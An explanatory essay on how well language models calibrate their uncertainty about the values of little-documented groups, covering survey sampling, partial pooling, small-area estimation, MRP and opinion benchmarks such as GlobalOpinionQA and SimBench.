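# Calibrating AI uncertainty about the values of groups with little training data

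## What does it mean to be uncertain about a group's values?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, often have to estimate what a population thinks is right, decent or worth pursuing. The population may be a country, a language community or a religious minority. Some of these groups are covered by millions of pages of text and decades of opinion research, and others by almost nothing. A model should be less confident about groups with less data, and research on calibration tests whether it is. "Values" has a fairly narrow sense here. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach in counting as values only standards for how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. This excludes beliefs about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and personal habits, such as attending religious services. The distinction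 is not always clear. When two of the paper's authors separately sorted 59 groups of survey questions this way, they agreed on about 80% of them.

A chatbot in Mumbai illustrates what such an estimate involves. Myna Bolo, developed by a local women's health charity called the Myna Mahila Foundation, answers questions on WhatsApp about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community. One test question came from a woman whose period was almost two weeks late and who asked whether to worry. A pregnancy test is the obvious advice, but telling her to take one "if you are sexually active" suggests that she might be, and she may be unmarried in a place with strong taboos on premarital sex. Myna Bolo's reply reassured her, listed common causes and suggested a test "if there's a chance". That reply scored zero on HealthBench, OpenAI's physician-written benchmark for health chatbots,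 because the scoring rule gave credit only for explicitly recommending a test if sexually active.

S. Dey and colleagues (2025) report the case in *Beyond the Rubric* and think the softer wording was right for these women. They may well be correct, but the judgement rests on two of the paper's authors, both native Hindi speakers with some health training, and on a check by the foundation, not on a poll of the women. Nearly all of the women might mind the blunt version, or only a third. An assistant has to act on a guess about that share, and it matters how good the guess is. The same difficulty arises elsewhere in the region. *OpenBloom* (2026) describes a chatbot in urban India whose contraception advice addressed the individual and ignored the family's part in the decision. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), on a menstrual-health chatbot for Pakistan, lists tone, directness and word choice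 among the things designers should fit to local expectations.

### From answers to a distribution

To learn a group's values, social scientists would ask a sample of people a fixed question with fixed options, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, with answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) take the replies from each country and divide the number of respondents who chose each option by the number who answered the question. The resulting percentages are the country's answer distribution. In their data, 41.2% of Americans rated a strong economy as more important than a good democracy, compared with 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national figure leaves out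 large differences within the country.

Much of this data comes from the World Values Survey, which has worked in about 120 societies since 1981. Its last complete wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries and regions in more than 50 translations, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The survey requires an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in very small ones and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. Samples of this size are large enough to study a nation but include few people from small minorities. A community that makes up 0.7% of the population would supply about eight of 1,200 respondents. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* records that the national team left out Jeju Island because less than 1% of the country's population lives there. National teams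 are required to translate the questionnaire into a language only if at least 15% of the population speaks it, so members of smaller language communities may have to answer in a second language. Gallup, which runs its own world poll, lists other sources of error that the usual margin of error leaves out, including faulty translation, non-response and the exclusion of people the sampling method could not have selected.

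### Three kinds of scarce data

A model can learn about a group's values from surveys, text, and preference ratings, in which people compare chatbot answers and choose the one they like better. A group can be well represented in one of these sources but poorly in another.

Scarcity of text is hard to measure. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of web pages is widely used to train language models, says its data has always leaned towards English. Its language statistics come from software that recognises 160 of the world's several thousand languages, so they don't cover most languages. Text about a group also differs from text by its members, since outsiders may have written it.

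The counts are easier to get for ratings, and they are small. PRISM, an international collection of chatbot ratings, has 1,303 raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 892 white raters and 12 Middle Eastern raters among them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the same raters, describes them as English-speaking crowdworkers and finds one African country among their countries of origin.

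Zimbabwe has one kind of data but lacks another. It has a national values survey, from which Agarwal and colleagues could draw a balanced sample of 100 respondents, but it has no raters in PRISM. When the same researchers wanted Zimbabweans to judge their model's answers, they could not find enough on the crowdwork platform Prolific. Whether India counts as a country with scarce ratings depends on the dataset. PRISM has only nine Indian raters, yet *PALMs* (2026) takes 192,696 Indian preference pairs from another collection, Community Alignment, and only 105,999 American ones. These counts don't show how many people gave the ratings. Agarwal and colleagues put the annotators of Community Alignment at 3,500 for all five of its countries, and we can't tell from that total how many of them live like the women who write to Myna Bolo. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025),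 the paper that introduced the collection, lists the restriction to five countries as a limitation and adds that nearly all earlier preference datasets are in English only.

A large amount of one kind of data does not simply make up for a lack of another. Agarwal and colleagues point out that ratings mostly record which generic chatbot answer people liked, and do not separate the values behind that choice from everything else that makes an answer likeable.

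### Disagreement and ignorance

Suppose interviewers ask members of two groups whether a health assistant may ask an unmarried woman if she is sexually active. In group A, 2,000 people answer and split evenly. In group B, only eight people answer, and they also split evenly. (Eight is the number of people the 0.7% minority would contribute to a national survey.) In both groups, the best prediction is that the next person has a 50% chance of saying yes, but we can be much less certain that group B as a whole is evenly split.

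A uniform prior treats every possible yes share from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any answers come in. With this prior, the best estimate of the share after k yes answers out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Each further answer shifts this estimate a lot when n is 8 but hardly at all when n is 2,000. Suppose ten more people in each group answer, and eight of each ten say yes.

| | Group A | Group B |
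|---|---|---|
| Answers so far | 1,000 yes, 1,000 no | 4 yes, 4 no |
| Best estimate of the yes share | 50% | 50% |
| 95% interval for the share | 48% to 52% | 21% to 79% |
| 95% range for yes answers among the next 100 people | about 40 to 60 | about 20 to 80 |
| Estimate after ten more answers, eight of them yes | 50.1% | 65% |
| 95% interval after those ten | 48% to 52% | 43% to 84% |

Group A's even split is disagreement. Its members hold different values, and interviewing every last one of them would leave the group as divided as before. What group B has on top of any disagreement is ignorance, on the observer's side, about where the group stands. More data would remove it. (The uniform prior is a crude starting point for B. Answers from comparable groups usually allow a better one, by a method called partial pooling.)

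Let p be the group's true yes share, and count each answer as 1 or 0. The variance of the next answer then splits exactly into two terms, E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p), where E is the expected value. The first term measures disagreement among the members, and the second measures ignorance of p. The terms are 0.2499 and 0.0001 in group A, and 0.227 and 0.023 in group B. Both pairs add up to 0.25, so a prediction about one person does not distinguish the groups. A prediction about a hundred people does, because individual differences largely cancel out across many people, while a mistake about p does not.

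The technical literature calls ignorance epistemic uncertainty and classes disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't reduce. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, found in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) among other places, is a fair coin, because no amount of data improves on a forecast of 50% heads. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) give a usable test for epistemic uncertainty, which is whether it would disappear if one could observe an endless run of answers.

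Randomness and ignorance vary independently. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), a paper on exam questions, crosses high and low randomness with high and low ignorance. On that grid, group A is high in randomness and low in ignorance, while group B is high in both. The paper singles out low randomness with high ignorance as the misleading combination, which seems right for values too. If three respondents all say yes, their community looks unanimous and may in fact be close to it, but under the same uniform prior the yes share could be anywhere from 40% to 99%.

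How much of the spread in a group's answers counts as irreducible depends on what is being predicted. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, studied individual raters instead of groups. In four large datasets, a person's earlier answers helped predict their later ones. Demographic details added little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party mattered. A good deal of the disagreement within a group can therefore be predicted from individuals' earlier answers, though it is still a fact about the group.

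A single set of probabilities is ambiguous if it has to express both variation among people and doubt about the model's own correctness. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) consider a model that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. This could mean that people differ or that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. They propose using the probabilities to represent variation among people and expressing doubt about the model's correctness separately. Measuring a model's confidence in practice, whether from its internal probabilities or from the percentages it writes out, is a separate problem.

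### Scoring confidence when no answer is correct

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. In the usual example, which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, repeats, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

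ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Pavlovic calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) for an example with nine predictions. The top bin holds three of them, with an average confidence of 0.87. Two of the three are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. This gap is weighted by one third because the bin holds a third of the predictions. Adding the weighted gaps from the other bins gives an ECE of 0.104.

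A model can have a low ECE without distinguishing between countries at all. Suppose that in 70 out of 100 countries, most people approve of some practice. A model that gives every country a 70% chance of majority approval has an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalizes this lack of discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. This model would score 0.21, while a model that predicted every country correctly with certainty would score 0.

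Both measures assume that every prediction is right or wrong, but a question such as whether a health assistant should ask about sexual activity has no correct answer in that sense. Researchers have often treated the majority's answer as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why this fails. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, a perfect predictor of the group would put 60% on the majority option. Because that option always counts as correct, the predictor has 100% accuracy but 60% confidence, which gives a calibration error of 0.40. It could reduce the error only by misreporting the group. Baan and colleagues checked this on real judgements, though these were about whether one sentence follows from another, not about values. With 100 people labelling each item, a hypothetical predictor that matched the human percentages exactly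 still had an expected calibration error of 0.25.

How we treat disagreement within a group is also a moral question. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that majority voting discards minority views, sometimes those of the people who know most about the matter. They do not claim that all disagreement is useful, and some of it is surely noise from careless respondents. But reporting only the majority's views can hardly give a truthful description of a divided community.

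A model should therefore try to match the group's distribution of answers. The simplest measure of how far off it is is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If a group answers 50%, 30% and 20% on three options and a model puts them at 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and the distance is 0.20. Baan and colleagues recommend this measure, and *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), on content moderation, similarly compares a model's probabilities with the fraction of human raters who gave each answer. Ordinary calibration also works for claims about the distribution, such as "More than half of group B would say yes", because they are either true or false.

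Small samples make it harder to measure a model's error, as well as to estimate a group's values. If a group is evenly split on a question, a model that predicts the split exactly would still show an average distance of about 0.14 from a sample of eight people, compared with 0.01 from a sample of 2,000. Part of any error that researchers measure on a little-documented group may therefore come from the survey's small sample.

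The natural way to express confidence about a share such as p is an interval. The test of such intervals is coverage, the proportion that contain the true value. Over 100 questions, good 90% intervals contain it about 90 times. If they contain it only 60 times, they are too narrow. Width matters as well, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value but gives no information about it.

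A model can be wrong about a group's average view, about how much its members' views vary, or about how confident to be in its estimate of the average. For example, a group's answers on a ten-point scale from "never acceptable" to "always acceptable" might average 4 but span the whole scale. A model that puts the average at 7 has the estimate wrong. A model that puts the average at 4 but has nearly everyone answering 3, 4 or 5 has the spread wrong, and an assistant that relied on it would treat the many people who answer 1 or 9 as unusual. A model that gets both right but gives the average as 4 plus or minus 0.1 based on eight interviews is overconfident. Checking a single group would not reveal this overconfidence, because the estimate happens to be correct. Detecting it requires counting how often the model's intervals contain the true average across many groups.

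An assistant can also misreport its own lack of data as disagreement within a group. "People in this community disagree about that" is a factual claim about the community, even though it sounds modest, and it is false if the community is nearly unanimous. When a model has seen only eight answers, or none, the accurate statement is that it has too little data to tell what the community thinks.

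## How should confidence change when data on a group is scarce?

Even when a survey has only eight answers from a group, or none, survey results from other groups usually limit what is plausible for it. Partial pooling is the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It determines what the estimate for a group with little data should be and how wide its error bar should be, so it can serve as a benchmark for language models.

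### Partial pooling

Suppose a random sample of n members of a group answers a question on a scale from 1 (never acceptable) to 10 (always acceptable), and their average answer is y. Answers within the group have variance s². The true averages of comparable groups have mean m and variance t².

We then have two rough estimates of the group's true average. The sample average y is off by sampling error, which has a variance of s²/n. The comparison average m is off by however much this group differs from the others, which has a variance of t². Suppose we mix them, with weight w on y and 1 − w on m. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the mixture is

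w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

The estimate is wy + (1 − w)m, and putting this w back into the error formula leaves a variance of t²(1 − w). Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, a review of the field, reach the same weight by two routes. One assumes that group averages and sampling errors both follow bell curves, and the other uses only their means and variances. (The formula works equally well for a single person who has given few ratings, and researchers have applied it to individual chatbot raters.)

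Suppose that s = 2.5, t = 1 and m = 5, and that the group's own answers average 8 however many there are.

| Answers from the group | Weight on its own answers | Estimate | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 6.3 | 0.75 | 4.9 to 7.8 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 7.7 | 0.33 | 7.0 to 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 8.0 | 0.08 | 7.8 to 8.1 |

The group's own answers get half the weight when n equals s²/t², which is only about six people here. This holds only if the six are a random sample. Pooling also helps when there is a little data. Five answers alone would give 8 plus or minus 2.2, an interval that extends past the end of the scale.

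As data on a group gets scarcer, the estimate should move toward the average of comparable groups and its error bar should widen. A model that moves the estimate without widening the error bar is overconfident. Suppose it puts a group with no data at 5, which is the best available estimate, but attaches the error bar that a thousand answers would justify. Its 95% intervals for such groups would contain the true average about 12% of the time. Some pull toward the average is correct when data is scarce, so when language models make cultures look more alike than surveys show them to be, that alone is not a calibration failure. It becomes one when a model states the result as firmly as an estimate for a well-surveyed country.

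As with groups A and B, more data on the group only slightly reduces the uncertainty of a forecast about one person. The standard deviation for a single member's answer falls from 2.7 with no data to 2.5 with a thousand answers.

### Where the standard fails

When a group has given no answers, its error bar depends entirely on t, which is estimated from surveyed groups. Unsurveyed groups, such as the people of Jeju Island, may well be more unusual. If t is 1 for surveyed groups but 1.5 for unsurveyed ones, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 81% of the time with no answers, 87% with five and 93% with fifty. Coverage is therefore worst where data is scarcest, and checking the intervals against well-surveyed groups would not reveal the problem.

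The formula also treats m and t as exact, but they are estimates. Datta and Ghosh give an extra variance term for each. With ten groups of five respondents each, these terms raise the standard deviation in the example from 0.75 to 0.87. With a hundred groups, they raise it only to 0.76, so the correction matters mainly when there are few groups.

The method also assumes that group averages follow a bell curve. The estimate holds up fairly well without this assumption, but the interval may not. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that nominal 95% intervals of this type can contain the true value as little as 74% of the time, and that coverage can fall further short as the estimate depends more on the overall average. For example, suppose there is no data on the group (n = 0), 74% of groups are at 5, and the rest are split evenly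 between just below 3 and just above 7. The standard deviation between groups is still about 1, but the interval from 3 to 7 misses the other 26%. Values on some questions could plausibly follow this pattern, with most societies close together and a few far away.

Armstrong and colleagues correct the problem by widening the interval enough to allow for any distribution with the same variance. When they applied the method to the effects of American neighbourhoods on social mobility, the corrected intervals were still on average only 12–25% as long as intervals built from each neighbourhood's own data. But the method guarantees coverage only on average across all the groups, not for each one. The intervals could meet that guarantee and still miss the truth for the same few unusual communities every time, and those may be the communities for which people most need an error bar.

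### Which groups are comparable?

A wrong m does more damage than a moderately wrong t. Suppose m is set to 5, the average for Western countries, but the group belongs to a family of societies whose averages centre on 7. With no answers from the group, the 95% interval of 3 to 7 contains the group's true average 48% of the time. Five answers raise that to 68%, and fifty to 90%.

A global average is safer than a Western one but can still be the wrong centre, for instance if most of the surveyed countries are rich or if the group resembles its neighbours far more than it resembles the world. Using the whole world as the comparison set makes t larger and the error bar wider. Using only close neighbours makes the error bar narrower, but it leaves fewer groups from which to estimate m and t, and they may be the wrong neighbours. Doubt about which neighbours to use should widen the error bar. If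 the group in the example is equally likely to belong to the family centred on 5 and the one centred on 7, its estimate before any answers are collected should be 6, with a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1.

Measures of cultural distance help somewhat in choosing which societies to compare. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, introduced the cultural fixation index, which quantifies how far apart two societies are. According to the London School of Economics, researchers previously had no systematic method for deciding which societies would make useful comparisons. The index adapts a statistic from population genetics and is roughly the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups. In the notation above, that share is t²/(t² + s²), or 0.14 in the example.

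In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) applied the index to religious groups rather than countries, using World Values Survey data from 243,118 respondents in 88 countries, by LSE's count. People who shared a religion were culturally more similar than people who did not, both within and across borders, so the comparison set for a religious minority should include fellow believers abroad as well as compatriots. Christians, Jews and Buddhists were fairly close to non-religious people on many dimensions. Hindus, Druze and groups that worship ancestors were far from them, so an average taken mostly from secular respondents would be an especially poor centre for an estimate of a Druze village's values.

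How much groups differ also depends on the question. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination on 22 topics, and found an average overlap of 93% between the groups' answers. For many questions, almost any sensible comparison set will therefore do. But countries overlapped less than the other kinds of group, and overlap was lowest for moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, which also uses the cultural fixation index, finds that the importance people attach to religion differs 5–10 times more across countries than the importance they attach to family, politics or work. Because the index is based on variances, t would be roughly two to three times as large for religion, if the spread within countries is similar.

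A model therefore needs a separate t for each kind of question. Raising t from 1 to 2 increases the weight on five answers from 44% to 76% and widens the interval for a group with no answers to about 1 to 9, nearly the whole scale. The women who write to Myna Bolo ask about sex and contraception, where the average from other groups is a weak guide.

### How survey statisticians handle small groups

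Governments faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A survey that is large enough for a state usually includes too few people from each county. Datta and Ghosh recount that in the early 1990s the US Congress nevertheless required regular poverty figures for counties and school districts. Such figures come from small-area estimation, a field whose "areas" can also be demographic groups. Its central method, which statisticians call "borrowing strength", uses data from similar areas to improve the estimate for each one.

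Its classic tool is the model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979. They needed income estimates for American places with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, and their estimates had smaller average errors than either the raw sample figures or the averages of the surrounding counties. The Fay–Herriot model replaces the single average m with a prediction for each area:

true value for area i = prediction from area i's known characteristics + area i's own deviation

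The prediction comes from a regression on facts available for every area, such as tax records, and t² becomes the variance of the deviations that the regression leaves unexplained. The partial pooling formula then applies as before. For values, this reduces the need to pick one comparison set, because a regression could use a community's country, religion and income together, and the data would determine how much each one matters. *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026) applies the model to agricultural statistics and adds information on which areas are neighbours.

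An area without data gets a weight of zero, as *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022) points out in a study of Peruvian districts, so its estimate is the regression's prediction. Areas with very little data can be harder to handle, because the model needs each area's sampling variance, s²/n, and a tiny sample gives a bad estimate of it. If three people all answer 8, their sample variance is zero, so the formula puts all the weight on those three answers and reports no uncertainty. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) reports this problem in 12 of 300 areas, where the usual variance formula gave zero, nearly zero or no result. It added an imaginary cluster of respondents to each of the 12, with the same prevalence as the larger region around it. Another remedy is to predict the variance from other areas.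 A small group therefore needs data from outside the group to estimate how much its members disagree, as well as to estimate their average answer.

Fay and Herriot's model starts from area averages. A second method starts from individual respondents, and also corrects for samples that do not resemble the population. It combines regression with poststratification, which means dividing the population into cells, estimating opinion in each, and weighting the cells by their true sizes:

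population average = Σ (people in cell × average in cell) / Σ (people in cell)

Suppose that 80% of a minority's respondents are under 30, although only 40% of its members are. If the young average 4 and the rest average 8, the raw average is 4.8. Poststratification, which weights each age group by its share of the minority's population, gives 6.4. But when the population is divided into many fine cells, each contains very few respondents. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, addressed this by estimating all the cells together in a model that partially pools them. This combination is called multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP.

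*Introduction to MRP* uses the example of a survey asking 5,000 Americans whether employers should be allowed to decline to cover abortion in insurance plans. Fifty states, six age bands, two genders, four ethnic categories and five levels of education make 12,000 cells, more than twice the number of respondents. If the survey included ten Hispanic people and all ten were opposed, an ordinary regression would estimate Hispanic support at zero. A multilevel model moves the estimate partway toward the average for other ethnic groups. For a category with no respondents, it uses that average.

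Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, tested the method against election results. They used national polls taken before the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections to estimate the result in each state, and did better than the models political scientists more commonly used. They expected the method to be used mainly for measuring opinion on issues, where its record is mixed. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, note that two earlier, more optimistic evaluations had covered only two and six survey questions. They tried 89, with national samples of the usual size of about 1,500, and found that accuracy varied widely between questions. It depended a good deal on how well the available characteristics of people and states predicted the opinion. Presidential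 voting is a favourable case because past votes predict it well. I know of no reason to expect equally good predictors for, say, a small community's views on contraception.

MRP also requires the survey and the census to use the same categories. The American census does not ask about religion, so *Introduction to MRP* could not use religion even though the survey recorded it. The survey let people identify as Middle Eastern, but the census data had no such category, so *Introduction to MRP* put those respondents in "Other". Religious and small ethnic minorities can therefore be lost as separate groups before any estimation begins.

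### Answers from the wrong people

Poststratification corrects for having too many young respondents, but not for having young respondents who are unusual for their age. Gelman (2007) explains in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* that the method treats the respondents in each demographic cell as a random sample of the people in that cell. English-speaking crowdworkers from a country are unlikely to be a random sample of their compatriots, even of those with the same age, sex and education.

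In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026) measured what happens to error bars when this assumption fails. They took the real make-up of the Estonian electorate from the census and simulated who would vote and who would answer a survey. About half the people voted. Only about 21% were willing to respond, and they were more likely than others to vote. Some respondents also falsely said they had voted. The researchers made 11 such datasets, drew 1,000 respondents from each, and fitted an MRP model to the survey answers.

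The model's 90% intervals contained the true turnout 3% of the time for groups defined by one characteristic, such as an age band, and 6% of the time for groups defined by two. The intervals averaged 13 and 17 percentage points wide, respectively, which would have been wide enough for sampling error alone. They missed the true turnout because the model didn't account for the survey's bias.

Niitsoo and colleagues then added the official turnout totals for 24 regions and a term for over-reporting. Coverage rose to 91% and 77%, even though the intervals shrank to about 4 and 10 points. Also correcting for who chooses to respond raised coverage to 96% and 90%, but the simulated voters mostly behaved as that correction assumes. The bias does occur in real surveys. In a phone survey around Estonia's 2023 election, 91.6% of 1,192 respondents said they had voted or would vote, compared with an adjusted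 turnout of 70.7%. The usual margin of error for such a sample is less than 2 points.

Researchers can check surveys about voting against official election totals, but there is no official count of moral views, such as how many people in a community think premarital sex is acceptable. Respondents have at least as much reason to give the expected answer about these views as they do about voting. An estimate of a group's values therefore has to allow for bias that researchers can't measure directly.

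Suppose that in the partial pooling example, respondents average half a point higher than their group and the formula doesn't account for it. With five answers, the 95% intervals still cover the truth 94% of the time because they are wide. Coverage drops to 73% with fifty answers and to practically zero with a thousand, because more of the same data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Replacing s²/n with s²/n + b², where b is the likely size of the bias, corrects the formula. More answers reduce only the first term. If b is half a point, the standard deviation after a thousand answers is 0.45 instead of 0.08, and an unlimited number of such answers provides no more information than 25 from a true random sample. If b is a full point, the equivalent is about six. Web text written by outsiders probably has this kind of bias, so the number of pages about a community is a poor guide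 to how confident a model should be in its estimate of that community's values.

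## How accurately do models estimate the values of little-documented groups?

Researchers test how accurately a language model estimates a group's values by giving it survey questions and comparing its output with the answers of real respondents. The score depends on which questions they choose, whether they tell the model which group to answer for, how they turn its output into percentages or an average, and how they measure the gap between that output and the survey.

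GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, is an early benchmark that later ones reuse. It combines 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the researchers recorded the probabilities that one Anthropic model gave to each answer option as its next token. They compared these with each country's answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A country's score is 1 minus this distance, averaged over the questions.

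When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. A model can resemble a group by accident, so the test of whether it can estimate a group's values is whether it answers correctly when the prompt names that group. Asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model moved closer to Russian opinion overall but missed badly on some questions. On sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians chose, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% chose. When the prompt was in Russian but named no country, the model's answers were not closest to those of Russians.

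Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) found in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* that models tended to make more errors about a country's values when the language used had less text online. GPT-4o answered 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of the relevant country, in 21 pairings of a country with a language. Each language's share of the world's websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. Error rates for the languages with the least online text were more than five times those for the languages with the most.

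The study counted an answer as an error if it was off by at least half of the true average. This rule is strange because it is stricter when the true average is low. On a scale from 1 to 10, a true average of 2 makes an estimate of 3 an error, while a true average of 8 allows anything above 4. Kazemi and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and at 10%, nearly every language had a high error rate and the link with online text was weaker. The 2024 models were therefore inaccurate for almost every language, with the largest errors concentrated where there was little text. More text might not always have helped, since what people post online in heavily censored countries can differ from what they tell an interviewer.

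### What a good score means

A distance from the survey means little without something to compare it to. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compare a model with a guess that spreads its percentages equally over all the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the group / equal guess's distance from the group)

Both distances are total variation distances. A perfect estimate scores 100 and the equal guess scores 0. Take the earlier example of a group that answers 50%, 30% and 20% on three options, which a model puts at 70%, 20% and 10%. The model's distance is 0.20, which may look respectable, but an equal guess would be only 0.17 away, so the model scores −20. (In practice the benchmark divides by the equal guess's average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down for a group that really is evenly spread.)

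SimBench draws on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, and Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on it. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the equal guess. Larger models scored higher, and scores rose closely with results on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so today's models would probably do better. The overall score also mixes values with economic games, personality tests and ratings of jokes. A separate part of the benchmark, with 6,343 test cases, covers narrower groups such as one age band or one religion, and models had most trouble with religious and ideological groups. (Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where they are divided.)

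The lack of a baseline explains a result for Mongolia. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked the 66 countries and regions of the World Values Survey by how closely their answers matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. It used the model's verbalised distribution, the percentages a model writes when asked how answers are spread, and the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on practically no Mongolian text. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, suggested that another model with a high score for Mongolia might have picked up indirect signals from regional media. The newer, much simpler explanation is that Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages are both spread almost evenly over the options.

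| Country | OLMo's agreement score | Equal guess's score | Share of the remaining gap that OLMo closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores, following SimBench's approach. Subtracting the score for guessing equal percentages for every answer shows a gap between Mongolia and the United States, which look equally well represented in the published scores. Liu and colleagues propose a different correction, which mixes the verbalised distribution with the token-probability distribution. It moves Mongolia from second place to tenth, still above 56 other countries and regions, so some of the artefact may remain. This matters particularly for groups with scarce data, because a model that has no information about a group and spreads its percentages widely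 will get a high score whenever the group is divided.

Minor choices in how researchers test a model can matter as much as the country they compare it with. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small open models with survey respondents from several countries. When one of them, a Mistral model, reasoned before answering and he sampled it repeatedly, its average squared difference from American respondents was 0.022. When he took only its most probable output, the difference was 0.188. By the same measure, Germany and Iran differ by 0.069. Two common error measures agreed only moderately on which set-ups were better, with a correlation of 0.465.

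### Agreement, placement and prediction

Much of the newer research still measures how closely models' own answers resemble those of a group. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 10 commercial models' answers to 47 European Social Survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was highest with Swedes and lowest with Bulgarians, a gap of 0.0896. The largest gap for any single social or demographic characteristic was smaller, at about 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Muslims had the lowest agreement of any religious or social group. Reweighting the national samples to give them similar mixes of age, income, religion and other characteristics barely changed the differences between countries.

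These figures are useful for judging an assistant that gives its own opinions, but they don't measure how well the same models can predict Bulgarians' answers, because nobody asked the models to predict them. A model might predict those answers well even if its own answers differ from those of most Bulgarians.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate the distribution of answers to ten well-known World Values Survey indicators in each of 40 named countries. They converted the models' estimates and the survey's results into positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart that places countries on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40 units.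 All four models did clearly better, with average errors ranging from 0.153 units for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen. They also mostly kept countries about as far apart as the survey does, and placed them clearly closer together in only three of eight comparisons.

The errors did not simply follow the amount of documentation. Iran had the smallest average error (0.09) and Thailand the largest (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five worst, though none of the three lacks text or surveys. But the study was unlikely to detect an effect of scarce surveys, because it included only countries with at least three survey waves since about 1999.

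Daryani and colleagues found that the models' information was out of date. When the prompt gave no year, a model's placement of a country matched a survey taken on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude) before the latest one. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically showed between 45% and 68% of the real movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 combinations of country and model. The problem would presumably be worse for a group whose last survey is old, although Daryani and colleagues did not test that.

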